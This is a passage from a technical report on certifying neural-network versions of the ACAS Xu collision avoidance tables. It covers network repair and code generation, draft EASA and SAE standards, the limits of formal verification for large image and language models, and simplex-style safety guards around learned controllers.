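In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point, and the guarantee covers its advice at those points. The proofs for the 2021 hybrid instead cover whole boxes, and the airliner table interpolates between grid points. Rounding lets engineers use Bak and Tran's method to follow the system through whole encounters.

Averaging costs over the belief state is a harder problem. The networks in the 2026 study learned only which advisory is best, with a 1 for that advisory and a 0 for the rest. As the researchers say, this changes nothing at the grid points, but it can change the advice when the position is uncertain.

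Suppose the aircraft is in position A with probability 0.6 and in position B with probability 0.4.

| | Cost of no advisory | Cost of a turn | Best advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.00 | 0.01 | None |
| Position B | 0.50 | 0.10 | Turn |
| Average by the table's costs | 0.20 | 0.046 | Turn |

A system that stores only the best advisory for each position has 0.6 in favour of silence and 0.4 in favour of a turn, so it stays silent. It does not record that a wrong advisory is nearly harmless in one position and dangerous in the other. The 2021 hybrid's networks estimate costs, but its proofs check only which advisory is best, so they do not cover a choice based on averaged costs either. Online costs raise the same difficulty. A proof for the complete system would have to bound the error in every cost, and few boxes might pass.

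### Repairing the network, or learning a new one

Another option is to correct the network itself, as Julian and colleagues had suggested. Muraro's master's thesis at the University of Padua, *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods* (2025), does this for the 40 HorizontalCAS networks. A solver looks for an input that violates a chosen property. The program then changes the output for that input by the smallest amount that satisfies the property. For instance, if the property requires an output of at least 0 and the network gives −5, the program changes the output to 0. It adds the corrected example to the training data and retrains the network. These steps repeat until the solver proves that no violation remains.

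Muraro reports that this works without loss of accuracy, although the loop is not guaranteed to finish in every case. Muraro calls the resulting networks "certified", meaning that a solver has proved the chosen properties; no authority was involved. The properties describe single decisions, so they have the same gaps as the ten used with Reluplex.

*Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, a concept paper from 2024, proposes replacing the table with a network trained from scratch by trial and error in simulation, with more kinds of observation and action and with several intruders at once. Such a network might perform better than the table, but there would be no table to compare it with, so neither hybrid design could supply the evidence for its approval. Meanwhile, a doctoral project, *Verification of Neural Network mechanisms of ACAS-Xu* (Boniol), aims to evaluate and improve the methods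 for compressing the tables and verifying the result.

### From the trained network to the code in the aircraft

Engineers train a network on a graphics processor with standard software, then rewrite it as a program for the aircraft's computer. The two versions may round numbers differently, so a proof about the trained network does not automatically hold for the version on the aircraft.

ACETONE, a tool from the Toulouse group, turns a trained network into simple C code that engineers can trace and test under DO-178C. According to the slides, the outputs of the two versions agree to about one part in a million. An error of that size can change the advice only where the two best costs are almost equal. This happens at very short distances, where Damour and colleagues found that the table's costs are very close together.

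Airborne software must also finish on time in the worst case, so engineers calculate an upper limit on its running time. For one ACAS Xu network, the limit was 6.1 million processor cycles with code generated by ACETONE and 36.8 million with code generated by Keras2C. The Keras2C limit was higher partly because the analysis tool could not tell which layer of the code was running and assumed the slowest each time. On a faster type of processor, the researchers measured the ACETONE version at 0.53 million cycles. At a billion cycles a second, that is about half a millisecond per evaluation, so a few hundred evaluations would fit easily into the one second available. If ACETONE's worst-case limit applied to the same processor, it would leave no margin.

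Networks with rounded inputs can be checked more directly. Engineers can run the final code at every grid point and build the list of corrections from its outputs, so that rounding errors no longer matter. Christensen and colleagues measured 46 microseconds per decision for VerticalCAS on a workstation. At that speed, all 36.5 million points take 28 minutes, and a computer a hundred times slower would need about two days.

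*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) builds rounding into the safety proof, extending earlier work that checks a network against proved safe regions. The proof models the controller and a source of bounded disturbances as opponents in a game, and shows that the aircraft stays safe under any disturbance within the bound. A tuning program then chooses how many digits each calculation needs to keep the rounding error within that bound. This method supports a claim about safety over the whole encounter, which a comparison with the table does not.

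### What the rules for learned components ask

DO-178C expects developers to trace code to written requirements, but no one can trace an individual weight of a neural network to a requirement. Vidot (2022) concluded in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis written with Airbus, that learned systems could not meet some certification objectives and could not yet be certified.

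A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard to fill this gap, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to the Toulouse slides, it sits between the rules for whole aircraft systems and those for software. It covers how to define the operating domain, manage data, and design and verify the trained model. DO-178C, or its counterpart for hardware, then governs the model's implementation.

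In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues applied the committee's draft objectives to the ACAS Xu hybrid. They warned that the committee had not yet published anything and that parts of their argument might have to change. Christensen and colleagues still describe the standard as forthcoming in August 2026.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, dated April 2024, runs to 283 pages and covers systems that assist people or work together with them. Among other things, EASA asks applicants to define the operating domain, to show that the model is stable throughout it, and to give a measurable bound on how much worse the model performs on new inputs than on its training data. EASA has since released a proposed Issue 03, dated June 2026, for ten weeks of comment. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning,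 which the 2024 concept paper on ACAS Xu would need, and of a third, more autonomous level of system.

The concept papers are guidance, and the binding rules will come from a separate process. According to Unmanned Airspace, that process is tied to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, opened for comment in November 2025, and that a second was due in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposed amendment in its paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026.

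The US FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. Christensen and colleagues class it, along with EASA's concept paper, as initial guidance, and it is not a standard under which a manufacturer can apply for certification. The FAA's research includes *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which concerns a learned system at Level A, the strictest software level. The paper uses Overarching Properties, an alternative to the usual certification rules. The notation in Damour and colleagues' assurance case is also based on Overarching Properties.

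Christensen and colleagues matched their safety nets to the objectives in Issue 02. EASA has not endorsed their reading, but it shows that a network copied from a table is an unusually easy case for certification.

| Demand | What an ACAS Xu network can offer | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Defined operating domain | The standard gives a range for every input | Sensor errors, weather and pilot delay also belong to the domain |
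| Data coverage | The training data are the complete table | The grid says nothing about points between its entries |
| Exact implementation | Engineers can run the final code at every grid point | With unrounded inputs, small errors can still change close decisions |
| Stability | Solvers can prove a constant advisory in most boxes | The advice has to change somewhere, and near those boundaries proofs often fail |
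| Bound on errors with new inputs | A check of the whole grid shows that no error is left | Issue 03 also asks for a bound in advance, and the known bounds are too loose for large networks |
| Correct requirements | The approved table can serve as the specification | Nothing in the comparison tests whether the table is right |

A network could satisfy every row of the middle column and still give an unsafe sequence of advisories if the decision table it copies gives one. The 2026 study also assumes that both aircraft broadcast their positions by ADS-B, that they do not coordinate, and that a pilot judges whether each advisory is safe to follow. An unmanned aircraft that turns automatically would need a different argument.

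No authority appears to have approved a neural collision avoidance logic. The current equipment standards for ACAS Xa are based on the published tables, and the documents that would govern a neural network are drafts, proposals or guidance. Christensen and colleagues cite research showing that learned components can meet the existing rules up to Level C, for example in a system that recognises runway signs. Collision avoidance logic must meet the stricter Level B, for which they consider standard methods insufficient.

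## Whether size decides what can be certified

If size decides which models authorities can certify, it is not size in memory. The ACAS Xu standard relies on tables that need gigabytes, while no authority has approved the networks that compress a prototype of those tables into 2.4 MB. The number of variables may matter more. The ACAS X model has a handful, and regulators in the United States and Europe accept it, but no one has made a comparable case for the far larger networks that recognise images or write text.

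### Memory and parameters

The table below compares the ACAS Xu prototype with two well-known networks. VGG-16 classifies photographs. GPT-2 is an early language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The memory figures for VGG-16 and GPT-2 assume four bytes per number.

| | Memory | Stored numbers | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype table | 2.4 GB | 600 million | 7 variables |
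| The 45 networks that copy it | 2.4 MB | About 600,000 | 7 variables |
| VGG-16 | About 550 MB | 138 million | 150,528 pixel values |
| GPT-2 | About 500 MB | 124 million | All the tokens in the text so far |

The ACAS Xu table is the largest of the four by both memory and stored numbers, but it is also the easiest to inspect. An engineer who wants its advice for one situation reads five costs, and correcting them affects only the situations that use that grid point. In a network, each weight influences the output for a large share of all inputs. Nobody can say what each of the 13,000 weights in a single ACAS Xu network is for, so having 138 million weights makes little difference to how easily a network can be inspected this way.

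Memory matters mainly because the software has to fit on the aircraft's computer. Christensen and colleagues note that the latest versions of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 MB. But engineers can save memory without machine learning. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses a graph of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. Such a graph can reproduce a table exactly, so its smaller size is not evidence of whether the advice is safe.

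### The number of possible inputs

A program was able to check run 13 of the ACAS X table at every cutpoint because there were few enough of them. This approach fails for images and text.

| Input | Calculation | Distinct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, run 13, without tau | 698,819 horizontal × 928,125 vertical combinations | 6.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels | 256 shades for each of 784 pixels: 256⁷⁸⁴ | About 10¹⁸⁸⁸ |
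| Prompt of 1,000 tokens | 50,000 choices for each token: 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | About 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ |

A check as large as the one on run 13 would not cover every five-pixel image. It would cover every two-token prompt, but only about half a per cent of three-token prompts.

Most of these images look like noise and most of the prompts are gibberish, but leaving them out does not help enough. If only one prompt in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ made sense, about 10⁶⁹⁹ would remain. (The ACAS X grid also contains many situations that airliners hardly ever meet.)

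Rounding helps much more with aircraft data than with images or text. Engineers can round altitude and distance to steps of 50 or 500 feet, and the sensors are imprecise anyway. Reducing a 784-pixel image to black and white still leaves 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images. It is hard to say what rounding text would mean, since "climb" and "do not climb" differ by two short words but have opposite meanings.

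The length of the decision sequence is another kind of size, and its effect also depends on the form of the input. With five advisories and 40 decisions, there are 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, possible sequences of advice. The NASA analysts did not have to list them, because each of the 4.8 million states in their model contains everything relevant to what comes next, so all the sequences that lead to the same state can share one calculation. A language model's state is the whole text so far. Two different texts never become the same text when the model adds more words, so they cannot share calculations in this way. ACAS X loses some of this advantage in flight, where its belief state depends on earlier measurements.

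### What verification tools could handle in 2026

Counting inputs does not settle the question, because a solver such as Reluplex can prove a property for infinitely many inputs at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far such tools now reach. The organisers ran 13 tools on the same set of problems, each with a time limit. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the network's outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. It had these results on some of the benchmarks:

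| Networks | Parameters | Input variables | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Synthetic "two-level lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Classifier for TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
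| Classifiers for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters predicts these results badly. VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved all its problems and left 77 of theirs undecided. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed the problems that a simple method could prove, and some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel.

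The type of calculation inside the network is part of the explanation. A ReLU unit is linear once the tool has determined whether it is on or off. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *x* times *x* lies between 0 and 1. A tool that bounds the two factors separately, without using the fact that they are the same number, gets a range of −1 to 1. Errors like this grow from layer to layer. The benchmark's designers had to make their transformers shallow and narrow for the tools to have some chance of verifying them, and the two networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

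The number of input variables also matters. A tool can cut the input region into pieces and treat each one separately. Halving the range of every variable gives 4 pieces with two variables, 32 with five and about 10⁹²⁵ with 3,072. This probably helps to explain why tools could handle the image generators, some of which contain transformer layers, when the input was five numbers. (Many of the weights in the lattice networks are zero, so their parameter counts overstate their complexity.)

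### What the tools proved

Each of the 18 results for VGG-16 proves that the network's answer for a single photograph stays the same when certain pixels change slightly. A similar proof that let every pixel of a 28 × 28 image change by up to one shade would cover 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, images, which is one in every 10¹⁵¹⁴ possible images. By contrast, the ACAS Xu properties cover ranges of distance, direction and speed that an engineer can describe in a sentence.

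Image benchmarks take this form because no one has a formula for "this picture contains a dog". The analyst chooses a picture with a known label and checks whether the network still gives that label after small changes to the picture. Networks often fail this test. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist such changes, labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. With 1,000 seconds for each image, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and stable for only 66 per cent. Faster tools would settle the undecided cases, but they could not prove stability for images where a small change does alter the network's answer.

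The competition also included properties that, in a sense, cover whole encounters, but for very small control systems. Each network in the cersyve benchmark combines a controller, a model of the system's motion and a safety condition. The property to be proved is that a system in any safe state within the permitted range stays in a safe state, which is the same idea as the invariant in the ACAS X proofs. The networks have between two and six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding violations in the other six.

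Even when a property is correct, the tool used to prove it can give a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues recorded 955 incorrect answers from one early prototype, 94 from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. These counts include reported violations for which the tool gave no valid example. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, but the designers had removed the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. An aviation authority would probably want something similar, particularly now that AI can write these tools. A team led by a Stony Brook University researcher had the AI tool Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in about two months, and it gave no incorrect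 answers in the main set of problems.

### Proofs about language

The language benchmark in the competition shows how far verification is from handling a modern chatbot. A language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns a sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing all of their numbers. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

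The two best tools solved all 1,080 problems and found the property false in 662 of them. Some of these violations may not matter, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs also don't cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the language interpretation.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses the whole of GPT-2. The method checks whether the model's choice of next token, out of 50,257, stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified 54 per cent of 50 test cases. Some certificates were false, so the researchers increased a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2. This eliminated the false certificates in their tests but reduced the share of certified cases to 40 per cent. The researchers chose the multiplier by experiment, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof.

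Replacing one word with another would normally change the numbers by much more than 0.002. A certificate also covers only one token, so a recommendation of 200 tokens would need 200 certificates, each depending on the text before it. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

### What the small model made easier

The small model probably helped with ACAS X. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, so engineers can plot the advice, choose a sensible grid and describe where a proof applies. Failure, meaning an NMAC, has an exact formula. An encounter lasts less than a minute, and the laws of motion limit where each aircraft can be when it ends. Without these features, the Johns Hopkins team could not have worked out safe regions and compared them with every cutpoint.

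These are all features of the problem, though, and engineers could keep them while using an enormous network. They could replace the 45 small networks with one fully connected network as large as VGG-16 and round its inputs to the prototype's 120 million grid points. Running it once would take about 138 million multiplications, so running it on every point would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. A graphics processor that performs 10 trillion a second would finish in under half an hour. Engineers could then list every disagreement with the table, as Christensen and colleagues did for small networks.

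Such a network would be pointless, and it would not fit in a computer with 512 MB. But the example shows that the number of parameters and the number of input variables affect the check differently. Ten times as many parameters make it take ten times as long. One more input variable with 50 possible values makes it take 50 times as long, and ten more such variables make it impossible.

ACAS X does not learn in flight and always gives the same advice for the same inputs. This is important for certification, but it does not depend on size. A manufacturer could freeze a language model's weights, switch off its random choice of words and protect the file with a checksum. The harder problem is that the model's inputs, which include everything anyone has typed so far, would almost never repeat.

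### What a small model did not settle

A model's small size is not sufficient for approval. The ACAS Xu networks are small, but they still failed over whole encounters despite proofs about their single decisions.

Regulators accepted ACAS X itself without a complete proof. The case for it also rested on simulations, flight tests, the European evaluation and a published standard that other organisations could examine.

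Because ACAS X is the last layer, its benefit was also easier to demonstrate. If it fails to alert when it should, the outcome is the same as it would have been without the system. Analysts can therefore use the same encounters without ACAS X as a clear baseline for the risk ratio, even though the system can also cause collisions by giving bad advice. A system that flies the aircraft all the time has no such baseline, because removing it would leave nothing flying the aircraft.

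In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, Bianco, who spent 23 years in the FAA's air traffic organisation, bases his explanation mainly on this role. He argues that the authorities could accept a system that overrides controllers because it acts only when the other layers have failed, only for the duration of the conflict and only by advising the pilot to manoeuvre. He also points out that the designers stated openly what ACAS X cannot do, such as detect an aircraft without a transponder, and that its development took about 15 years. In his view, the debate over artificial intelligence in air traffic control should instead be about which functions a system performs and how much authority it has.

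Some of his article is less reliable. He writes that the units on aircraft use neural networks to compress the table, but he gives no source, and the research on these networks describes them as proposals. The term "limited authority" could also mislead, because the short duration of ACAS X's authority does not make its mistakes less serious. Its authority lasts only a few seconds, but during that time its instructions take priority over the controller's, and the FAA classes an incorrect resolution advisory as a hazardous failure.

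The seriousness of a failure may matter more for certification than the size of the input space. The runway-sign system that could meet the rules for Level C takes in camera images, which have far more possibilities than the ACAS X grid, but collision avoidance must meet the stricter Level B.

### Putting a small guard around a large model

If a component is too complex to verify, engineers can try to prove properties of the equipment around it. This method, called a simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. A simple, trusted controller watches an experimental one and takes over when necessary.

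Kouskoulas and colleagues added a safety controller to ACAS X that checks whether a safe escape will still exist a second later, assuming that the main controller might issue any advisory on its list. The safety controller tests seven escape plans, each consisting of one or two advisories, and allows for a pilot who takes five seconds to respond. Because the calculation doesn't depend on how the main controller makes its decisions, the same safety controller could monitor a table, a neural network with billions of parameters or a human operator. Kouskoulas and colleagues suggest using it with neural networks and with systems that continue to learn in service.

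A related method uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value stays positive as long as the aircraft is in a safe state. The guard changes a command only if the value would otherwise fall below zero. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) is about using this method on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

A system with a guard still needs a small, explicit model, but the model is in the guard instead of the learned component. The guard needs a formula for failure, a description of how the aircraft can move and good measurements of where they are. When the measurements were worse than the proof assumed, the guard for ACAS X reduced the number of NMACs but did not eliminate them.

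In the difficult encounters that Kouskoulas and colleagues built, the guard did better alone than together with ACAS X. The large main controller is therefore worth having only if it performs better in other ways, for example by alerting less often in ordinary traffic. A guard that plans for the worst case may lose this advantage by interrupting flights that would have been safe. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), nuisance alerts have led crews to switch their equipment to standby or to a mode that gives only traffic advisories, so an overcautious guard could end up giving no protection. The guard for ACAS X did not increase the number of reversals in the difficult encounters, which is reassuring, but those encounters were already dangerous and do not show how often it would intervene in ordinary traffic.

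### Giving a large model less to do

Another approach is to limit the learned component to a few actions. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) trains a transformer to keep air taxis and similar aircraft apart at low altitude. The transformer's only commands to each aircraft are to slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

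A short list of actions makes the system's behaviour easier to monitor but does not guarantee good choices. If two aircraft are converging and the network tells both to hold their speed every time, they will collide even though it has used only permitted actions. Limiting the system to a few actions is easier to justify when it acts early and an independent layer can catch its mistakes. Speed changes suit this arrangement. Katz and colleagues report that studies found little benefit from them in the last minute before a collision, but that they may be more useful for separating aircraft earlier.

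The layers have to be independent. Suppose the learned system misses one conflict in 1,000 and collision avoidance fails to resolve one in 50. If the failures are unrelated, one conflict in 50,000 gets past both. If both systems use the same faulty position data, the figure could be as bad as one in 1,000. An approval that relied on the second layer would need evidence about shared causes of failure, which testing each layer separately would not provide.

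*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Agent Mallard, which simulates every candidate instruction under uncertainty before issuing it. Because it relies on predefined routes, it chooses from a list of options instead of searching all possible flight paths, which brings the problem closer to the form that made ACAS X manageable. But a simulation covers only a sample of possible futures, whereas a proved guard covers all those its assumptions allow. The simulation's results also depend on how realistic the simulator is. The evidence so far consists of reviews by expert controllers and initial tests, and a full evaluation is still under way.

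### Language models in the cockpit

Language models have entered this field as advisers to pilots, a role quite different from collision avoidance. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects a language model to the flight simulator X-Plane. The system makes recommendations based on relevant passages from aviation documents and the state of the simulated aircraft, and the pilot makes the decision. For instance, it might suggest an alternate airport after a system failure, taking the weather into account. The researchers did an initial evaluation with professional pilots and describe their findings as early steps.

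An adviser like this would be easier to approve than a system that could fly the aircraft, since the crew can reject a poor suggestion. This protection depends on the crew having the time and information to judge the suggestion. A crew choosing an airport may have several minutes, but a crew responding to a resolution advisory has only seconds and is expected to obey, so the ability to reject advice would offer much less protection.

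A language model would also be a strange choice for collision avoidance, because the inputs are already numbers and a small table can choose among the few advisories in less than a millisecond. A guard based on proved safe regions could block many of the model's bad choices, but the guard would then provide most of the safety. A language model is more useful for open-ended problems, such as relating an unusual failure to several hundred pages of manuals, but a guard's checks are hardest to specify for these problems. A program could confirm that the airport LeRAAT recommends is within range and has a long enough runway, but it could not easily detect that the model had overlooked a paragraph that made a different airport the better choice.
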